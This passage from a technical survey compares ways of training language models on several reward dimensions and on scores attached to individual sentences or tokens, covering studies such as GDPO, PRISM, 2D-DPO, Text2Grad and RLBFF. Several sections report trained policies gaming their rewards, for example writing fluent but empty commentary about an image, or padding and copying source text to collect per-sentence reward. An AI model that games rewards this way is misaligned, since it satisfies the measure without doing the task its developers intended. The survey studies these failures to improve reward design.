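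These gains may not come from correlations. Multiplying every reward by 10 would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged but make CorrGRPO's ten times as large, so the two methods can take steps of very different sizes with the same learning rate. The main coding comparison doesn't include a version of GRPO that skips dividing by the standard deviation, which would be informative because the reward scale affects its step size too.

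### Image captions and continuous quality scores

The strongest result for GDPO with continuous scores comes from image captioning. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models on three dimensions that resemble accuracy, completeness and writing quality:

- Precision is the share of a caption's separate claims that are true of the image and refer to something a person could point at in it.
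- Recall is the share of the claims in a reference caption, written by GPT-5-mini, that the new caption covers.
- The language score is the average of a model's ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence.

Models split the captions into claims and checked each claim, so all the training scores came from models. The language score counted only if the caption was between half and twice the length of the reference.

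The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three benchmarks. DCScore measures whether a caption is correct and complete, CaptionQA measures whether another model can answer questions about the image from the caption alone, and CapArena compares captions directly.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Summed GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
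| GDPO | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| GDPO without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| GDPO without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| GDPO without the language score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Summed GRPO made the model worse on all three benchmarks, while GDPO improved it on all three. The difference was far bigger than in any test with rule-based rewards. Removing precision or the language score also had a large effect, so those two dimensions carried information that the others did not, whereas recall added little.

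Ye and colleagues explain the result with a proposition that, in summed GRPO, a response's advantage depends only on its total score if the other responses stay the same. Captions with very different strengths can therefore get the same advantage. But a developer who chooses a weighted sum is asking for this. If one point of precision is worth one point of recall, captions with equal totals should get equal advantages. GDPO distinguishes between them by giving more weight per point to the scores that happened to vary least in the group, which isn't obviously a better guide to quality than the total.

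A difference in scale is another plausible explanation. If precision varied most, it had the most influence on the plain sum, and the policy could raise its total by saying less, since a short caption has fewer chances to be wrong. Captions got shorter under summed GRPO. They also got shorter under GDPO when the researchers removed the lower length limit and allowed captions up to three times the reference length. The average length fell from 313 to 80, and DCScore fell from 54.0 to 39.4. Testing summed GRPO with each reward rescaled by a fixed factor would help show whether captioning needs GDPO's separate normalisation for every prompt or just better weights.

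The definition of a dimension mattered as much as the algorithm. When Ye and colleagues dropped the rule that every claim must refer to something a person could point to, DCScore fell to 39.2. The model had learned to write fluent commentary about an image's balance and harmony, which earned rewards but gave the reader little information.

### Training separate policies and combining them

Liang and colleagues avoid combining rewards during training. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to write responses that fail on any of them. To choose each next token, it adds the policies' raw scores for every possible token, called logits, and subtracts those of the negative policy:

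$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Suppose a model is choosing between 1869, the correct year, and 1859. The accuracy and concision policies each have a weight of 0.55, and the negative policy's logits are subtracted with a weight of 0.1. The accuracy policy gives 1869 and 1859 logits of 3 and 0, the concision policy gives both a logit of 1, and the negative policy gives them 0 and 2. The combined logits are 2.2 and 0.35, so 1869 becomes more than six times as likely as 1859.

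Liang and colleagues derive the formula from the best policy for whole responses. Applying it one token at a time is an approximation, because the best next token also depends on how the rest of the response could turn out. The policies share one language model, with a short learned prefix for each, so the method doesn't need several full models. But it runs the model once per policy for every token, which means four times the computation with three rewards.

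A developer can change the weights $\alpha_k$ after training. In a test with rewards for correctness, format and length, raising the weight on any one gave the best result on that measure. PRISM also scored higher than the other methods on helpfulness and safety, where the rewards came from learned models. On Alpaca prompts, it averaged 3.41, against 3.26 for summed GRPO and 3.20 for GDPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it led both by at most 0.05.

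Its largest lead on science questions was 17.8 points, with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, mostly because it learned the required format much better. On GPQA, the harder of the two tests, it followed the format 81% of the time, compared with 26% for GDPO, and answered 33% of questions correctly, compared with 28%. The published table gives a lead of 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of the averages behind it doesn't match the scores beside that average. Recalculating the average in the same way as the other rows reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

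### Teaching by order of priority

Jang and colleagues also train a separate specialist for each kind of reward, but they then distill the specialists into a single student model. The student writes a response, then learns to match a specialist's probabilities for each token. After training, the student needs no extra compute to run.

The method chooses a teacher for each response by checking the rewards in order of priority. In the simplest version, a specialist in correctness and reasoning teaches the student if the answer is wrong, or if the answer is correct but its reasoning scores below the group's average. If the answer is correct and its reasoning is at least average, but the response is less concise than the group's average, a conciseness specialist teaches instead. A response that passes every check needs no correction.

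A conciseness specialist might still push the student toward tokens that make its reasoning worse. The method therefore represents each specialist's advice as a list of changes to the student's log probabilities, one for each possible token. Write $d$ for the chosen teacher's changes and $\Delta_c$ for those of a higher-priority specialist. If they point in opposite directions, the method removes the part of $d$ that conflicts:

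$$d \leftarrow d - \frac{\min\big(\langle d, \Delta_c\rangle,\, 0\big)}{\lVert \Delta_c \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\Delta_c$$

With only two possible tokens, if $d$ is (1, −1) and $\Delta_c$ is (0, 2), the result is (1, 0). The teacher can still raise the probability of the first token but can't lower the probability of the second, which the more important specialist favors.

Jang and colleagues measured each result as a share of the best specialist's improvement on that reward. The student kept all of the improvement in accuracy and reasoning quality, and 47% of the improvement in conciseness. A simpler alternative, averaging the specialists' weights with more emphasis on correctness, kept 73% of the improvement in accuracy, 84% in reasoning quality and 44% in conciseness.

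But the specialist in correctness and reasoning had already achieved 39% of the conciseness improvement, so the conciseness teacher added only 8 percentage points. With four specialists and five rewards, the student kept 91% of the improvement in accuracy and 89% of the improvement in reasoning correctness, but it did slightly worse than the original model on checking its work and on efficiency. Its average over all five rewards was 39.6%, compared with 42.4% for the reasoning-correctness specialist.

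Removing conflicting advice seemed to protect the top priorities in the four-specialist version. Without that step, the student kept only 54% of the accuracy improvement, though the standard errors were 13 to 15 points and each version had only one training run. A strict order also leaves less for the later teachers to do, because they receive only responses that have passed every earlier check. For an essay on the Suez Canal, for example, the policy would learn completeness only if its responses passed the accuracy check often enough.

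## Scores and comments attached to parts of a response

A single score or label for all of response B in the Suez record gives the policy the same signal about the wrong year as about the good passage on trade. Annotators can prevent this by scoring individual sentences or marking the phrases they object to. In the best-controlled test, on toxic text, giving each sentence its own share of the reward worked much better than giving the same total at the end. The evidence for general chat is weaker, because the methods that used localised labels usually also had more or better labels than the methods they beat.

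### Which sentence earned the score

Suppose response B opens with the wrong year, "The canal opened in 1859", spends two sentences on trade and then repeats itself. If B scores below its group's average, GRPO makes all four sentences less likely. Given enough samples, the policy can still learn to keep the sentences on trade and drop the wrong year, because similar sentences on trade will also appear in responses with the right year, where they get a positive advantage, while the wrong year will keep appearing in responses that score badly. With a label on the year itself, the policy would learn the same thing from far fewer samples.

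PPO partly addresses this problem by training a second network, the value model, to predict after each token what reward the finished response will get. If the prediction drops from 3 to 1 when "1859" appears, PPO attributes the drop to that token. But the value model has the same problem as the policy, because it has to learn from whole-response rewards that a wrong year lowers the score.

### Errors that people marked

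*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used PPO with more detailed human feedback to train T5-large, a small language model, to answer factual questions from passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked the spans of each answer that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and the spans that were false or unverifiable. They also noted any information missing from the answer as a whole. They seldom agreed on an error's exact boundaries, but they agreed reasonably well on which clause or sentence contained it.

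The researchers therefore trained three reward models that work at different scales. One checks each clause for relevance, one checks each sentence for factual errors, and one scores the whole answer for completeness. The first two give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_{k,j})\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

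where $R_k(x,y,j)$ is model $k$'s score for segment $j$ and $T_{k,j}$ is that segment's last token. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the paper's weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, three sentences from response B would earn the following rewards, before the completeness reward at the end:

| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
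| The canal opened in 1859. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| It shortened the voyage from Europe to India. | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Ships could reach India sooner. | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The last sentence only repeats the one before it, but it still adds to the total reward because it is true. Rewards that add up over sentences can encourage length in this way, and the length of answers depends heavily on how the rewards are weighted. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average answer from 110 tokens to 75. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the average rose from 102 tokens to 179, and the policy copied large parts of the source passages into its answers.

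Annotators compared answers to 200 test questions from a policy trained with localised rewards and one trained on a single preference reward. They found fewer errors of both marked types in the answers from the policy with localised rewards. They judged its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The result was closer for overall quality, where they judged its answer better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, or about 61 answers to 49. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

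Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers in pairs, so it was a better use of annotators' time for this task. However, the answers were short, and marking a response of several thousand words would take much longer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of where the reward is placed, because a policy trained on more reliable judgments should do better regardless of placement. The preference reward model agreed with human choices only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model got 70.9% of its own comparisons right.

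### The same total in different places

A second experiment in the paper comes much closer to isolating location. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic, using Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human judgments, as the only source of reward. Perspective returns a toxicity $P$ between 0 and 1. One policy received $1 - P(y)$ at the end of its text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused:

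$$R_j = P(y_{1:j-1}) - P(y_{1:j})$$

Suppose the toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third, and empty text counts as 0. The rewards are then −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to −0.5. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the total always equals the whole-text reward minus a constant, and only the timing of the rewards differs.

The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity among them. This maximum averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with the reward at the end and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent, and toxicity fell faster during training. The results are averages over three training runs.

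Scoring parts of the text separately clearly helped here, but the task suits this method. Toxicity often depends on a few words, and Perspective can score an unfinished text about as easily as a finished one. The texts were also at most 48 tokens long. An essay's quality depends on more of the text, and a reward model may struggle to judge an argument that has only begun.

### Sentence scores inside DPO

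DPO's implicit reward $h(y)$ is a sum over tokens, so it splits into one part per sentence. Li, He and colleagues (2025) used this in *2D-DPO* to train on sentence scores. They built their dataset, HelpSteer-2D, from the prompts and responses in HelpSteer2. They split each response into sentences and had GPT-4o score every sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity.

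The method combines a sentence's five scores into one number, $q$, with weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the shorter response has $N$ sentences, it keeps the $N$ best sentences of the winner and the $N$ worst of the loser. It pairs the winner's best sentence with the loser's worst, and so on down the two lists, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(q_{w,k}\, h(y_w^k) - q_{l,k}\, h(y_l^k)\big)$$

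where $y_w^k$ and $y_l^k$ are the sentences in pair $k$. If A has three sentences and B has five, training ignores B's two best sentences. That could protect its account of trade.

Among the sentences it keeps, however, the loss lowers the probability of a good sentence in the losing response more than that of a bad one, because a larger $q_{l,k}$ increases the downward push. Li and colleagues describe the opposite, writing that the better parts of a losing response receive less optimisation. The paper's printed code has the same problem. It turns an average score between 0 and 4 into a multiplier between 1 and 2, then divides by the mean multiplier of the sentences it keeps. If B's wrong year scores 1 and its passage on trade scores 4, the multipliers are 0.77 and 1.23. Other things being equal, the code pushes the passage on trade down 1.6 times as hard as the mistake.

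The table shows win rates on the first version of Arena Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | 2D-DPO, helpfulness only | 2D-DPO, five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 25.1% | 29.4% | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3-8B without preference training | 3.0% | 3.7% | | 6.9% |

For the two instruct models, 2D-DPO led DPO by about 1 point, and the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 2 points either way. Moving from DPO to sentence-level helpfulness scores made a smaller difference than that, as did moving from helpfulness alone to five dimensions. Changing $\beta$ had a larger effect. With Qwen, 2D-DPO scored 30.3% at $\beta = 0.2$, 29.2% at 0.1, and 27.4% at 0.5.

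The gain was much clearer for the model without prior preference training, where 2D-DPO nearly doubled DPO's win rate. But we can't attribute that gain to the positions of the scores alone, because DPO used the same responses without any of GPT-4o's scores. 2D-DPO therefore had thousands of extra judgments from a model closely related to the judge. The main comparison lacks a useful control, which would average each response's sentence scores and use the result as a DPO offset, keeping the extra labels but discarding their positions.

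To check the labels, Li and colleagues had five people review each of 500 samples. The majority accepted GPT-4o's score in 84.7% of cases for completeness and 99.4% for safety. The safety figure means little, since more than 98% of sentences got the top safety score. They also trained a 72-billion-parameter model to predict the sentence scores, which let them label new responses. Over three rounds of training on the policy's own responses, Qwen's win rate rose to 28.3%, 29.8% and then 30.7%.

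### Steps taken by a software agent

A software agent's work divides into steps, such as clicking a button or typing a search, and a developer can test a step by letting the agent continue from it. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* used this to get most of the labels for its reward model, called Similar. From each step, the agent ran several simulated continuations, which gave three of the five dimensions:

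- Odds of success is the share of continuations that complete the task.
- Efficiency is the reduction in the average number of steps still needed, divided by the number needed at the start.
- Helpfulness divides the credit for finishing the task among the steps it requires, and is negative when no continuation succeeds. (The printed formula has the sign reversed, but the paper's worked example has it right.)

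GPT-4o judged whether each step was relevant to the task and whether it followed coherently from the previous one. The reward model learned to predict all five scores, and a gate like ArmoRM's learned to weight them.

The researchers used Similar to rank possible actions and trained agents on the rankings with DPO. One agent, OS-Atlas, improved from completing 20.2% of tasks to 37.3% on WebArena, a test of website use, and from 30.4% to 34.9% on phone tasks. When an untrained Llama model ranked the actions instead, the WebArena figure rose only to 22.4%. Every reward model in this comparison scored individual steps, so the results show that better step scores help, but not how much worse a reward for the finished task would have been.

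The test that removed dimensions didn't involve training the agent. It used the scores to choose among actions while the agent was working.

| Dimensions used | Phone tasks | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 20.6% |
| Relevance and coherence | 31.5% | 22.5% |
| Helpfulness, odds of success and efficiency | 34.3% | 35.9% |
| All five | 35.4% | 38.2% |

The three simulated dimensions account for most of the gain, especially on WebArena. Annotator agreement was a poor guide to how useful the labels were. Annotators agreed most often with the coherence labels (93.5%), which helped least. They agreed least often with the odds-of-success labels (78.8%), which on their own helped more than any other dimension except helpfulness. This is probably because someone looking at a single click can judge whether it follows from the last one but can't see how twenty later attempts would turn out.

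Sentences are harder to test this way. A policy could write several endings after each sentence of an essay about Suez, but a person or a model would still have to judge the finished essays.

### From a critique to individual tokens

A written comment often identifies the part of a response it is about. For example, "B gives the wrong year" applies to one number. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns such comments into token rewards. GPT-4o reads a response, reasons about its quality, writes a critique, and quotes the phrases that best support its praise and its criticism. Each token in a praised phrase gets +1, each token in a criticised phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0.

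An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to produce the critique and the quoted phrases, so it could comment on new responses during PPO training. The critique affects the policy's loss only through the phrases the model quotes after writing it.

PPO passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens, and the share shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.95, a token 20 places before a wrong year gets 36% of the penalty and one 50 places before it gets 8%, ignoring the value model's corrections. Some of this sharing is sensible, since a sentence that begins "The canal opened in" commits the policy to naming a year.

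The table compares Text2Grad with PPO trained on a single score per response. ROUGE-L measures overlap with human-written summaries, the coding figure is the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks, and the last row is a win rate.

| Test | PPO | Text2Grad without written reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, ROUGE-L | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Coding | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
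| AlpacaEval 2 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

(The paper's text gives the lead on summaries as 6.7 points, but that is the lead over DPO. The lead over PPO is 2.9.)

The middle column shows the results when GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining what was wrong. These labels were just as localised, yet on two of the three tests the policy did worse than with one score for the whole response. So localised labels can make a policy worse when they are poor, and asking GPT-4o for its reasons first seems to have made the labels much better.

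More labels didn't help either. When Wang and colleagues had individual tokens labelled instead of phrases, about 70% of tokens got a nonzero reward, many of them function words. Labelling phrases covered only about 30% of tokens and cost much less. With token labels, the summaries scored 0.196 on ROUGE-L, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the idea that Text2Grad works merely by supplying more labels, but the token labels were also noisier, so the test changed both the number of labels and their quality.

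Human feedback worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, with a ROUGE-L of 0.286 against 0.291. GPT-4o's annotations for all three tasks cost $72.65 in total, and each training step took 9% to 11% longer than in ordinary PPO, so cost is not a major obstacle when a model supplies the labels.

Their accuracy on open-ended questions is more of a concern. On UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4o had marked only 46% of the tokens that the reward model marked as bad, and the reward model missed 78% of GPT-4o's bad tokens. Human reviewers still accepted 82% of its annotations. These results can all be right, because a critique such as "this is vague" could reasonably apply to any of several phrases. But the policy is penalized for whichever phrase the reward model marks.

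### Missing facts and connected sentences

Response A's only fault is that it leaves out the effect on trade, and no phrase in A can be marked for that. A method that must attach criticism to existing text will mark something else. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique is that a summary omits a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which the quoted criticism doesn't mention. This is consistent with the annotation instructions, which let GPT-4o mark a phrase that more important content could replace. The policy learns to avoid those phrases, but the reward doesn't indicate what to write instead.

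Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring completeness for the answer as a whole, which gives up localisation for that dimension. The approach worked, since the policy's answers became shorter and left out more relevant information without the completeness reward. Their annotators could also look for missing facts in source passages, whereas someone judging an essay without a source has to know what it should have included.

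In HelpSteer-2D, completeness is a running score that generally rises as the response covers more of the request. If three sentences score 1, 2 and 4, the third gets the most credit, although some of it belongs to the first two. A fourth sentence that only wished the reader luck could also score 4. Using the change in the score instead, as in the toxicity experiment, would give the four sentences 1, 1, 2 and 0.

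Even then, separate scores handle dependencies between sentences badly. After giving the year as 1859, response B might add that the canal had been open for ten years by 1869. The second statement is false but follows from the first, so penalising both counts one mistake twice, though rewarding the second for consistency would be worse. If two sentences make the same point, an annotator who marks the later one as redundant may be penalising the better version.

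## Turning written reasons into yes-or-no criteria

A developer can also train on a comment by turning it into a yes-or-no question about the whole response, such as whether it is complete. This works even for omissions, which can't be marked in the text. NVIDIA researchers built a reward model this way in 2025. It beat a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses by 5 points on one benchmark and 7 on another, but the leads shrank to 3 and 2 points when the model had to answer the same question throughout. No one has yet cleanly tested whether criteria taken from people's reasons work better than criteria a model makes up.

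### From a comment to a criterion

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started from the human comments in HelpSteer3. (The name stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback.) The data have 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and up to three people's comments on each response. The researchers turned the comments into criteria in five steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, lists the criteria behind each comment. For each one, it quotes the supporting words and then answers yes, no or partially.
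2. A program discards any criterion whose quotation doesn't resemble the comment, which removes 2.2% of them.
3. The researchers drop criteria about overall helpfulness, because every comment opens with a stock phrase about it.
4. They drop the 13.8% of criteria that a response only partly met, since "partly" could mean 10% or 90%.
5. They keep a criterion only if all the other annotators of that response raised one in similar words. A second model measures the similarity, so "correctness" can match "accuracy".

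In early spot checks, DeepSeek-V3 often invented criteria when it didn't have to quote the comment, so the first step requires a quotation.

The last step removes by far the most criteria, cutting about 1.2 million (roughly five per comment) to about 100,000, or 33,000 if we count the three annotators' versions of each as one. Comments with any criteria left have 1.27 on average, which implies that about two thirds of the responses drop out.

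The 33,000 criteria have only 1,414 different names, and more than half of them are a single word, such as "clarity". In the Suez record, the comment that B "gives the wrong year and repeats itself" would become something like "accuracy: no" and "avoidance of repetition: no", with no mention of the year. These criteria are therefore closer to two-level dimension scores than to atomic reasons.

Criteria drawn from written reasons still have an advantage over ordinary dimension scores, because the annotators chose what to write about. RLBFF, for example, has a judgment on coherence only where three people thought it worth mentioning, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators had to score it for every response.

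However, the filter favours criteria that everyone notices. If only one annotator knows that the canal opened in 1869 and the others don't mention accuracy, the correction is lost. As the paper describes it, the filter also compares only the names of the criteria, not the annotators' answers to them. If the other two annotators had praised B's accuracy, all three would have raised the same criterion while disagreeing about whether B met it.

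The filter that kept 33,000 criteria worked better than a looser or a stricter one. The resulting reward model scored 76.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 72.3% for the looser filter, which kept 95,000 criteria, and 73.7% for the stricter one, which kept 11,000. The 33,000-criteria filter also did best on RM-Bench, though the differences were smaller.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted criteria against the original comments. A majority agreed with both the criterion and its answer in 112 cases (88.9%). Agreement among the volunteers was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447. So perhaps one label in nine misrepresents what the annotator wrote, which seems tolerable for training data. The volunteers did not check whether the annotator was right.

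### The reward

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to read a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a criterion $c$, and to answer Yes or No. The reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x,y,c)$$

If the model gives Yes a probability of 90% and No 10%, the reward is log 9, or 2.2. At 50% the reward is 0, and at 99% it is 4.6. A reward of 0 therefore means the same thing for every prompt, which isn't true of a Bradley–Terry reward. The model needs to generate only one token, so it is about as fast as an ordinary reward model.

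Wang and colleagues argue that this reward suits GRPO better than a plain 1 or 0. If every response in a group meets the criterion, a 1-or-0 reward gives them all a 1 and the policy learns nothing from the group, whereas their log-probabilities almost always differ a little. The formula also stretches differences between probabilities near 0% or near 100%. In the researchers' simulation, responses with a probability of Yes above 99% had 3.3 times the average influence on the update, compared with 1.9 times when the probability itself was the reward.

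That could be a drawback as much as a benefit. Suppose the model is nearly certain that four responses meet the criterion, and gives them probabilities of 99.0%, 99.2%, 99.5% and 99.8%. Their rewards are 4.6, 4.8, 5.3 and 6.2, which GRPO turns into advantages of about −0.9, −0.6, 0.1 and 1.4, so the policy learns to avoid the first response and imitate the last. This is useful if the small differences reflect real differences in quality. If they are noise, the policy learns from meaningless differences, as it does with fluency under GDPO.

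### One question or several

The table compares four reward models or ways of using them. All started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and used the same collection of prompts and responses.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on preferences | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes or no, trained only on whether the response is helpful | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| RLBFF, asked about accuracy of information in every test | 81.9% | 70.9% |
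| RLBFF, asked a question chosen for each test category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The main comparison is between the first row and the last. For the last row, the researchers picked a criterion for each category of the benchmark, such as "correctness of answer" for maths. They couldn't give a Bradley–Terry model this help, because it doesn't take a criterion as input.

On RM-Bench's safety questions, the choice of criterion nearly reveals the right answer. The criterion was "safety compliance" when the model should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it should help, so whoever chose the criterion had to know which kind of question it was. With these criteria, RLBFF scored 96.9% on safety. With accuracy as the criterion for every question, it scored 92.2%, close to the Bradley–Terry model's 91.4%.

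For JudgeBench's logical reasoning problems, the criterion was "ethical compliance". Wang and colleagues say they used whatever best described each category, but ethics has little to do with logic puzzles, so this criterion may have been chosen because it scored well. When accuracy was the criterion for every category, the score on those problems fell from 74.5% to 69.4%, and the overall lead over the Bradley–Terry model fell from 7.4 points to 2.0, which is about 7 of the benchmark's 350 pairs.

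The model in the second row is a useful control because it uses hardly any of what people wrote. Its labels come from the stock phrase at the start of each comment, with "perfectly" or "mostly" helpful counted as yes and the rest as no. RLBFF with one fixed question scored 2.0 points higher than this model on RM-Bench and 0.5 points lower on JudgeBench, so extracting 1.2 million criteria brought a fairly small improvement.

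The RM-Bench gain came from the hard pairs, in which the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. On these, RLBFF with one fixed question scored 79.6%, against 72.2% for the helpfulness model and 64.2% for Bradley–Terry, so it was less likely to prefer a wrong response because of its style. The choice of question may partly explain this, since a long, tidy answer can seem helpful without being accurate.

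But plain preferences can produce the same resistance. Wang and colleagues report that the multilingual Bradley–Terry model from HelpSteer3-Preference got 80.0% of the hard pairs right and scored 82.4% overall, while the English one scored 73.7% on JudgeBench. RLBFF's best results are 1.2 and 2.6 points higher than these last two scores. This comparison favors Bradley–Terry because it picks the best Bradley–Terry model for each benchmark after seeing the results. The baseline in the table is a fairer comparison because its training data is a closer match. Still, changing the mix of preferences can evidently matter about as much as adding criteria.

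The advantage was also small when Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. RLBFF led by 1.1 points on each benchmark (72.5% to 71.4% and 64.0% to 62.9%), even with criteria chosen for each category.

### PrincipleBench and the reasoning version

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness, so Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test other qualities. HelpSteer3's annotators had also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as repetition or missing information, but NVIDIA had not released this data. The researchers reworded seven of these faults as criteria. They kept cases where all three annotators agreed and only one of the two responses met the criterion. The benchmark has 487 pairs covering general chat, science, code and languages other than English.

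RLBFF scored 91.6% on it. The Bradley–Terry model, which is not given the criterion, scored 89.5%, or about ten fewer correct pairs. RLBFF was clearly better at spotting repetition (100% vs. 89.7%) and slightly worse on factual accuracy (89.4% vs. 91.5%).

A model can therefore get almost nine in ten pairs right by picking the better response overall and ignoring the criterion, so PrincipleBench is a weak test of whether a reward model follows the criterion it receives. A stronger test would use pairs like the Suez one, where the less accurate response is more complete. A model that follows instructions should pick B when asked about completeness and A when asked about accuracy.

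Wang and colleagues also trained a judge model, based on Qwen3-32B, that reasons about the criterion before answering Yes or No. It takes about 100 times as long as the version that answers directly. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, the highest result on JudgeBench's leaderboard at the time, but only 83.8% on PrincipleBench. The researchers suggest that reasoning models learn to prioritize correctness over qualities such as clarity. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning version also did worse on factual accuracy (84.0% versus 89.4%) and on science and maths prompts (70.8% versus 89.6%). The reasoning may not be the cause of the lower scores, since this version started from a different model with fewer than half as many parameters.

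### The trained policy

Wang and colleagues then used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Each training prompt came with one of the extracted criteria, which the policy did not see. The policy wrote four responses, and the judge model scored them on that criterion. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-32B with the Bradley–Terry reward model.

The table also includes two runs that started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The RLBFF run, reported in an appendix, used the plain reward model, which answers without reasoning. The Bradley–Terry run comes from HelpSteer3-Preference and used the reward model trained on English pairs. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and WildBench has 1,024 prompts from real users. Language models judged the responses in all three tests.

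| Policy and reward model | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, Bradley–Terry | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, RLBFF with reasoning | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, before training | 8.29 | 5.7 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Bradley–Terry | 9.24 | | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, RLBFF without reasoning | 9.17 | 11.9 | 59.2 |

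The 8-point lead on Arena Hard v2 may not come only from the difference in training labels, because only one of the two reward models reasons at length. Arena Hard v2 consists largely of maths and coding problems, where a judge that works through the answer should do better. Reasoning also helps without any criteria. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a reasoning judge model trained on the same preferences as the Bradley–Terry baseline scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, 4 and 6 points above that baseline. Training the policy with that judge model would have been a much better control.

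The Llama runs come closer to a fair comparison, since neither reward model uses reasoning. The Bradley–Terry policy did slightly better on both tests the two runs share. The comparison isn't perfect, because the runs used different reinforcement learning algorithms and the Bradley–Terry run used the best of the reward models tried. Still, if criteria from human comments added 8 points by themselves, we would expect some sign of it here.

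Using one criterion per prompt may also limit what the policy learns. If the surviving criterion for the Suez prompt is "avoidance of repetition", an essay with the wrong year earns the full reward as long as it doesn't repeat itself. But other prompts will reward accuracy, and the policy may learn from them to be accurate on every prompt. A developer could also have the reward model check accuracy on every prompt and count the other criteria only if the response passes.

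### Criteria written by models

A language model can also write a rubric (a list of criteria for judging responses to one prompt) without annotators. *OpenRubrics* (2025) provides a large collection of rubrics, with criteria divided into hard rules stated explicitly in the prompt and broader principles of a good response. *CDRRM* (2026) has a model compare the preferred response with the rejected one and write criteria that would explain the choice.

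Models are not yet very good at writing their own criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each of 1,147 prompts. Two people worked on each prompt separately, and a senior reviewer merged the results. Judge models that wrote their own rubrics picked the better response about 58% of the time, and the researchers report a gap of 27 percentage points in favour of the human rubrics. So the judges could check criteria fairly well but struggled to write the right ones. They tended to miss unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

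The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including some where the worse response was longer or better formatted and some where judge models had reasoned badly. More importantly for this comparison, the rubric writers saw only the prompt, so they set their criteria in advance, whereas HelpSteer3 annotators commented on particular responses. RubricBench is good evidence that human judgment helps in choosing criteria, but it doesn't test whether reasons are the best way to collect that judgment.

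*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in model-written rubrics for medical questions, which captured the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria that experts had written. Showing the model expert rubrics for similar questions helped, but training it on expert rubrics brought its rubrics closest to the experts'.

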